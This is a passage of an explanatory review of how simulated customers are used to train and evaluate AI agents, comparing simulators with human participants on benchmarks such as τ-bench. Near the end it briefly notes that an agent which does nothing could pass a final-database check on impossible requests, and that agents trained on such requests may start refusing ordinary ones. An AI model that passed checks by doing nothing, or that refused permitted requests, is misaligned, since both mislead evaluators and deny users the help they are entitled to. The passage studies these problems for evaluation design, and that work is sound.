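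Including a simulated user in the training data isn't enough to prevent the damage. Fei and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on Song and colleagues' EnvScaler data, which includes conversations with gradual disclosure, and its average on the conversational tasks fell to 68.60. However, the comparison didn't equalise the amount of training, and an older Qwen3 model produced the EnvScaler data and may have been a poor teacher for Qwen3.5-4B.

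The StateForge data also did little to improve an agent's ability to ask for a missing detail. On BFCL's 200 missing-parameter tasks, fine-tuning on all three formats raised the 4B model's score from 25.5% to 27.0%, a gain of three tasks, and lowered a 9B model's score from 27.5% to 23.5%, a loss of eight. The gradual conversations of Song and colleagues, in which the user also held back details, brought a clearer gain. The models and test set-ups differ, but the pattern makes sense, because an agent that receives one complete request after another gets little practice in noticing missing details.

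### Reinforcement learning without stages

The best StateForge results came after reinforcement learning, which gave the agent the complete description at the start of every attempt. The main reward was

R = M / (N + U),

where N is the number of changes in the target, M is the number the agent got right, and U is a penalty for changes that nobody asked for. The jacket and lamp task has three changes. An agent that handles the refund correctly but forgets the lamp earns 2/3. If it also changes one unrelated value, it earns 2/4. A smaller reward for correct formatting makes up a tenth of the total.

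This reinforcement learning raised the 4B model's average on the conversational tasks from 85.33 to 91.17, far more than fine-tuning had. The model had already trained on staged conversations, and Fei and colleagues didn't run the same reinforcement learning on a model that hadn't, so the gain isn't evidence that releasing tasks in stages helps. It does show that an agent can get better at serving simulated customers while practising on tasks it sees in full.

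### Customers who change their minds

Each stage's target has to contain the previous stage's target, so the simulated customer can't revise an earlier request. Suppose the jacket customer asks for a refund to the credit card, waits until the agent has arranged it, and then decides on the gift card after all. The stage 1 target would contain "refund to credit card", and the stage 2 target would contradict it. Fei and colleagues give the example of a counter that one stage sets to one and the next raises to two, where their method has to put both effects in the same stage.

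Real users often correct themselves and their agents. *PersonaForge* (2026) examined logs of people working with AI agents and found a user-correction rate of 38.7% in multi-turn sessions, compared with 2.0% in sessions with a single user message. Some of these corrections respond to an agent's mistake rather than express a new wish, but staged conversations without revisions leave out both kinds.

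Revisions also seem to be harder for models than longer conversations. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks in which the user replaced or withdrew earlier requirements. The average score was 0.778 when the final task arrived in one message and 0.469 when the model had to work it out from the changing conversation. In a control of the same length, where the user stated the final task at once and then kept confirming that nothing had changed, the score was 0.734. Extra turns alone therefore lowered the score only slightly, though the control doesn't test gradual disclosure, since it reveals everything at the start.

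Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, keep such conversations checkable by working backwards from a benchmark question with a known answer. They make that question the user's final request and invent earlier versions that lead up to it. The user can reveal a detail, revise one or switch to a new task, but can switch only after stating every detail of the current task. Unlike the StateForge rule, this condition depends on what the user has told the agent, not on what the agent has done. With two changes of each kind, GPT-5.5's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%.

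The same idea works for agents that change a database. In *Trajectory2Task*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first record a series of tool calls that works, then write a simulated customer whose final wishes match the result of those calls. The customer might ask to return an item and then decide to exchange it, or add a further request. The final database is known in advance, so an ordinary final-state check still applies. StateForge could do something similar by giving each stage its own complete target and dropping the rule that later targets must contain earlier ones, as long as the agent's tools can undo what the customer no longer wants.

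Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 2,872 successful conversations, including 706 in which the customer changed or extended the request. The models' success rates on new shop tasks were:

| Customer | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers missing details | 47.7% | 72.0% | 69.0% | 73.6% |
| Gives missing details only when asked | 25.9% | 68.6% | 56.0% | 69.6% |
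| Changes or extends the request | 48.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 61.8% |

Both models improved most with customers who waited to be asked. They improved least when customers changed or extended their requests, even though about a quarter of the training conversations included such requests.

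## How realism trades against coverage

Coverage can mean the share of a task's items that the simulated user conveys in a dialogue, or the range of situations in a dataset, such as angry customers, impossible requests and changes of mind. Realism tends to reduce both. Real customers forget to mention things, so a simulated customer who always conveys every item is unlike many of them. Real customers also mostly make ordinary requests. If one customer in 200 asks a shop to cancel an order that has already arrived, a realistic set of 1,000 dialogues will contain about five such requests, too few to teach an agent much or to measure how well it handles them.

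### Six items at 95% each

After the jacket customer asks for an exchange, six items are still hidden. Suppose the simulated user conveys each of them with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it conveys all six is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.735,

so only about 74% of dialogues convey the whole task, although the average dialogue conveys 95% of the six items. For 95% of dialogues to be complete, each item would need a probability of about 99.1%.

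Missing items lower the agent's score. If every item is necessary, an agent that solves 80% of tasks when it hears everything will score about 59% on the test. The drop is smaller in the jacket task, because the agent can read size M in the order and the gift card matters only if L is sold out. Omissions also tend to cluster, since a customer who leaves early skips everything they haven't yet said. For the same average coverage, clustered omissions leave fewer dialogues incomplete than independent ones.

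A script avoids the problem because code fixes what the customer conveys at each turn. Every agent gets the same information in the same order, and a tester can repeat the customer's side exactly. But a scripted customer can't respond to the agent, so it may answer a question about size with a postcode. A model that improvises from the record can answer the question and will word the answer differently each time, but nothing tracks what it has left out. Even SpokenUS, whose disclosure curve closely matched the human one, conveyed every item in only 82% of its dialogues.

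Shim and colleagues let the simulator improvise, but they track what it has conveyed and re-run any dialogue in which a checking model finds something missing. With a cooperative customer, 97.8% of their MultiWOZ dialogues were complete on the first attempt. The tracker made no visible difference there, since a simulator with only a prompt also reached 97.8%. The rate fell to about 90% when the customer was impatient and also asked for services the agent couldn't provide.

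Enforcing coverage can also hide an agent's mistakes. When L is sold out, an agent that never asks how the customer wants the refund should fail the test. If software adds the gift card to the customer's last message, or repeats the run until the card is mentioned, the results won't show that failure. Full coverage is therefore better for testing how an agent uses information than for testing how well it gets information.

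### People playing the same customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* tested how lifelike simulated users are by comparing them with people. In the study, 451 adults in the United States played the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three sessions per task. They read the customer's instructions in a side panel, typed one message at a time, ended the conversation with a stop command and then filled in a survey. Then 31 language models played the same customers with the same agent, which ran on GPT-5.2.

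The people wrote much less politely and much more briefly than a typical simulator:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a politeness marker, such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach, such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

These counts come from matching words and patterns, so they are approximate. In one conversation, the agent retrieved the wrong reservation, and the person just repeated "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologised, asked for help and told the agent to add bags to that reservation anyway.

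People also spread their information out more. On a subset of 50 tasks, they used 32% of their words in the first two messages, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. In an example about returning an air purifier, the person took eight turns and GPT-4o took three. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes the difference to the person revealing things only when prompted, but the person and GPT-4o opened with nearly the same message, and both gave a name and postcode when asked. The person's conversation ran longer partly because the agent's first attempt to find the account failed.

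The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The researchers conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". Four models trained to imitate users made the task harder instead, which the researchers attribute to poor instruction-following rather than realism.

The human figure might have been lower still without quality control. GPT-5 screened the sessions, and the researchers kept only those it passed. Its criteria included making a reasonable effort to complete the task and not inventing facts. Such screening removes people who only want the payment, but it may also remove people who behave like careless or discouraged customers.

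### When a person's mistake becomes the agent's failure

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of these human sessions and had a language model sort the failures by cause. It attributed 21% of them to the customer. In one airline task, the customer should have asked for three checked bags in total and a change of passenger, but asked for four bags, didn't mention the passenger and gave the wrong reservation number. The paper presents this exchange as an example of a simulator error, but *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* attributes the same messages to a person.

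An agent that does what such a customer asks will fail the final-state check. The check is unfair here because the participant is only acting out an assigned goal. If a real customer asked for four bags, four would be the right number, because no hidden record would contradict the request. A real customer can still forget a condition, wander off the subject or give up before the agent has finished, and in those cases it's harder to decide whether the agent should have prevented the problem.

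Human users' mistakes explain part of why simulated users seem easier for agents to serve. On this set of tasks, the agent's success rate was 70% when GPT 5.4 Mini played the user with an ordinary prompt and 61% when people did. After Kantharuban and Mueller removed failures caused by the user or the test environment, the rates were 81% and 75%. The gap shrank from nine points to six, though the two groups no longer contain the same selection of tasks.

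People often disagreed with the check. In the survey, they considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Neither figure shows that the check was wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may not notice that the agent ordered the wrong item. They may also consider the task unsuccessful when the agent rightly refuses a forbidden request. A developer who wants to know whether customers will be satisfied needs to measure that separately.

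### Why sounding human isn't enough

A simulator can produce the right average success rate while making easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard. To detect this, the researchers behind *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* used a measure adapted from *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an earlier comparison of people and simulated users on τ-bench. They sorted tasks into five groups by difficulty and calculated

E = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − h_b|,

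where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N is the total, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. If the agent solves 90% and 40% of them with simulated users but 70% and 60% with people, both averages are 65%, but E is 0.20.

The researchers then prompted GPT-5-mini to act more like a person by revealing information gradually, varying its tone, expressing uncertainty, pushing back and showing frustration after errors. On the 50 tasks, the share of words in the first two messages fell from 43% to 38%, nearly halfway to the human level, so a pacing instruction can affect a capable model. The model also became less polite, but it now expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and E rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Because the prompt changed several habits at once, the result doesn't show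 which of them made the success rates less accurate.

Kantharuban and Mueller found the same conflict across several methods. Their own method, CUE, condenses a person's finished conversation into a list of numbers and turns the numbers into written instructions about behaviour and style. The prompt for the model playing the user contains these instructions and eight examples from other people's conversations.

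They measured likeness to people in three ways: whether a judge could tell the simulated user from a real one, how closely it resembled the person it was imitating, and how well a set of simulated users matched the variety among people. They separately measured the agent's results, including its success rate, whether it passed or failed with the same customers, and who caused the failures.

The table includes two rival methods. PPol automatically searches for ways of writing personas that make simulated users look human, and RealUserSim extracts a profile from a real conversation. In the third column, 0 means the judge couldn't tell the simulated user from a person, and 0.5 means it always could.

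| Model playing the user | Method | Detectability | Agent's success | Failures caused by the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (people) | | | 61% | 21% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | ordinary prompt | 0.44 | 70% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | PPol | 0.09 | 39% | 53% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | RealUserSim | 0.24 | 50% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.18 | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | ordinary prompt | 0.38 | 40% | 9% |
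| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | PPol | 0.17 | 27% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | RealUserSim | 0.32 | 29% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.14 | 73% | 16% |

With GPT 5.4 Mini, PPol's simulated users were the hardest to tell from people, but the agent's success rate was 22 points lower with them than with real users. The agent's success rate differed by only nine points when the users came from the ordinary prompt, though these were the easiest to tell from people.

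The last column explains much of this. A model given a lifelike persona often played the customer badly. These failures included ending the conversation before the agent could act, abandoning the assigned role and giving wrong details. Excluding failures caused by users or the environment, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with PPol and Gemini, close to the 75% with people. The persona had mostly added failures caused by the customer, whose share of failures was more than four times the human share.

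CUE did better, but not with every model. It came closest to the human rate with Gemini and only equalled the ordinary prompt with GPT 5.4 Mini. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it missed the human rate by 35 points, compared with 21 for the ordinary prompt. For Gemini, the reported rates imply that the test environment, rather than the user or the agent, caused most of the failures under the ordinary prompt. Environment failures include conversations cut off at the length limit, so CUE's advantage with Gemini may come partly from avoiding those cutoffs.

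All these comparisons used one agent, so they don't show whether a simulator with a more accurate success rate would also rank several agents as people would.

CUE's simulated users also wrote like real people more often than other simulators' users did, but they covered less of the variety in how people write than two of the alternatives. Kantharuban and Mueller compared writing styles in 5,284 casual conversations from PRISM, a study with participants from many backgrounds. Within a small stylistic distance, 81% of CUE's conversations had a human neighbour, compared with 67% for the next-best method. But only 69% of the human conversations had a CUE neighbour, while two other simulators reached 80% and 78%.

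### Profiles, examples and bad agents

Detailed user profiles can help simulations predict people's ratings of assistants. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which people got help from nine language models with maths problems or writing. It extracted a profile of each person from the conversation and used GPT-4o to play that person. GPT-4o also rated the assistants in the simulated conversations. With profiles, the correlation between those ratings and people's rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing.

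The profiles also shortened the messages. Without one, the simulated maths student wrote 89.5 words per message, compared with 15.5 for people, and the best profile cut this to 23.5. More detail wasn't always better. For maths, a profile covering only how the person interacted worked best, and simulators followed fewer of those traits when the profile was longer. Dou and colleagues took each profile from the conversation it was meant to reproduce, so the results measure how well a simulator can imitate a known person, which is easier than predicting a new one.

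Differences between people limit how accurate such predictions can be. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In 35.3% of these cases, only one person reached the right answer, so a single simulator run could not match both outcomes.

A simulator should also react when the agent changes. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes more than 4,000 conversations about shopping for clothes, in which people talked to either a helpful agent or a deliberately confusing one without knowing which. A simulator that relied on a prompt stayed polite and patient with the confusing agent. Simulators that used human conversations, either as examples or for fine-tuning, became more frustrated and rejected more suggestions, even though they had seen only conversations with the helpful agent. A trained detector still recognised nearly all the simulated conversations,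 partly because their grammar was flawless and their turn-taking too predictable.

### Adding difficult customers on purpose

Developers who want variety across a dataset don't have to wait for it to occur naturally. Shim and colleagues built customers with four kinds of difficult behaviour, drawn from marketing research and real chat logs, and tested five agents on 89 MultiWOZ and 157 τ-bench tasks. The second column below averages the relative loss over all five agents and both sets of tasks, and the last two columns give success rates on τ-bench:

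| Customer | Average relative loss | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| Asks for something the tools can't do, such as a window seat | 12% | 41.7% | 36.8% |
| Digresses, and complains if the agent ignores it | 29% | 39.5% | 32.3% |
| Becomes impatient and abusive after delays or failures | 11% | 45.1% | 37.6% |
| Sends fragments, such as "Book train, 2" | 18% | 45.4% | 39.3% |

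Shim and colleagues re-ran dialogues with missing items, so the agents' losses don't come from customers never giving the information. Agents talking to digressive customers more often failed to make a necessary tool call. Agents facing angry customers apologised more, which used up the 30 steps allowed per conversation. The step limit therefore contributes to some of the losses, especially for GPT-4.1-nano, which often ran out of steps when it ignored customers' small talk and they complained.

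Describing the same behaviours in a prompt had less effect. On MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of tasks when the prompt told the simulated customer to digress and write fragments, and 76.1% when separate model calls produced those behaviours. Nine annotators preferred the version with separate calls in about 70% of comparisons, but they only compared the two simulators with each other, so their preference doesn't establish that either matches real difficult customers.

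Shim and colleagues chose how often each behaviour occurs, so the set isn't a sample of ordinary customers either. In the 50-task human sample of *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, only 1.3% of messages contained words of frustration. The true rate could be higher, because participants with nothing at stake may be calmer than customers who have lost money. Adding difficult customers also removed one real situation from the test. Shim and colleagues left out eight tasks in which the agent should transfer the customer to a human, because agents facing difficult customers made such transfers too often.

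The artificial mixture worked well as training data. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 78.8% across the five customer types when trained only on cooperative customers, and 86.9% when trained on a mixture with equal shares of the four difficult types. The largest gain was with customers who asked for unavailable services, from 61.2% to 85.7%. Performance with cooperative customers also rose, from 91.6% to 93.5%. The test customers came from the same simulator as the training customers, so some of the gain may reflect the model learning patterns specific to that simulator.

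Impossible requests need a different kind of check. If a customer asks to cancel an order that has already arrived, the correct final database is often the same as the initial one, so an agent that does nothing would pass a check that only compares databases. *Trajectory2Task*, which Wang and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, instead lists required and forbidden actions. In this example, the agent must look up the order and must not call the cancellation function. The same method covers requests that the tools allow but the shop's policy forbids, such as cancelling an order for someone who hasn't proved their identity.

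Because Wang and colleagues start from recorded tool calls, they can add ambiguous, changing and impossible requests and still score them. They vary the tasks by taking random paths through the available tools, and a language model judges whether a real customer would plausibly make each resulting request. This check can remove absurd tasks, but it can't make the remaining ones occur as often as they do in a real shop. Fei and colleagues instead vary the conversation, giving each StateForge task three formats with the same target.

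### Choosing a user for testing or training

A tester comparing two agents has good reason to prefer a controlled user. If one agent gets a forgetful customer and the other a thorough one, the difference in their scores is weak evidence of which agent is better. Random omissions also shrink real differences. If a task requires six items and the user provides each one 95% of the time, true success rates of 80% and 60% would be measured as about 59% and 44%. Disclosure gates are more lifelike than a fixed script, but they give different agents different amounts of information, so the score combines winning the customer's trust with completing the task.

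Such a test still works when the simulated customer's wording is stiff or too polite, as long as every agent faces the same customer. It doesn't work if the customer makes the skill under test unnecessary. For example, if the customer puts the whole task in the first message, the test is repeatable but can't show which agent asks better questions.

Someone deciding whether to put an agent in front of real customers needs to know how often those customers will succeed with it. A controlled score of 78% is little help if they will succeed 64% of the time. Some customers will mistype a number or leave early, and the agent has to handle them too. For this purpose, a simulator is acceptable even if a detector immediately recognises it as simulated, provided the agent succeeds and fails with it much as it does with people. Discarding every run that the customer spoiled would make the forecast too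 optimistic. Reporting those runs separately keeps them in the forecast without blaming the agent for all of them.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* suggests using both simulated users and people. Testers would compare agents on many tasks with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set that covers every domain and a range of difficulty, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. Cost is the main reason not to use people throughout. In *SimulatorArena*, a maths conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with the best simulated user.

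The mix of requests in training doesn't have to match real use, because the purpose is to give the agent practice. Impossible requests can make up 20% of training dialogues even if they make up 1% of real ones, though a developer should check that the agent hasn't started refusing ordinary requests. Odd wording does more harm in training than in a comparison of agents, because the agent can learn to depend on it.

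A missing item that turns a good attempt into a failure does more harm in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can discard the dialogue and lose only some data, but in reinforcement learning, the failure lowers the reward for questions the agent was right to ask. Forgetful customers can still be useful if the check allows for them, for example by requiring the agent to ask about the refund before choosing one.

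It is still unknown how lifelike a simulated user has to be for training. Meshi and Goldman propose training agents from scratch with highly realistic simulators and then measuring how those agents perform with people.
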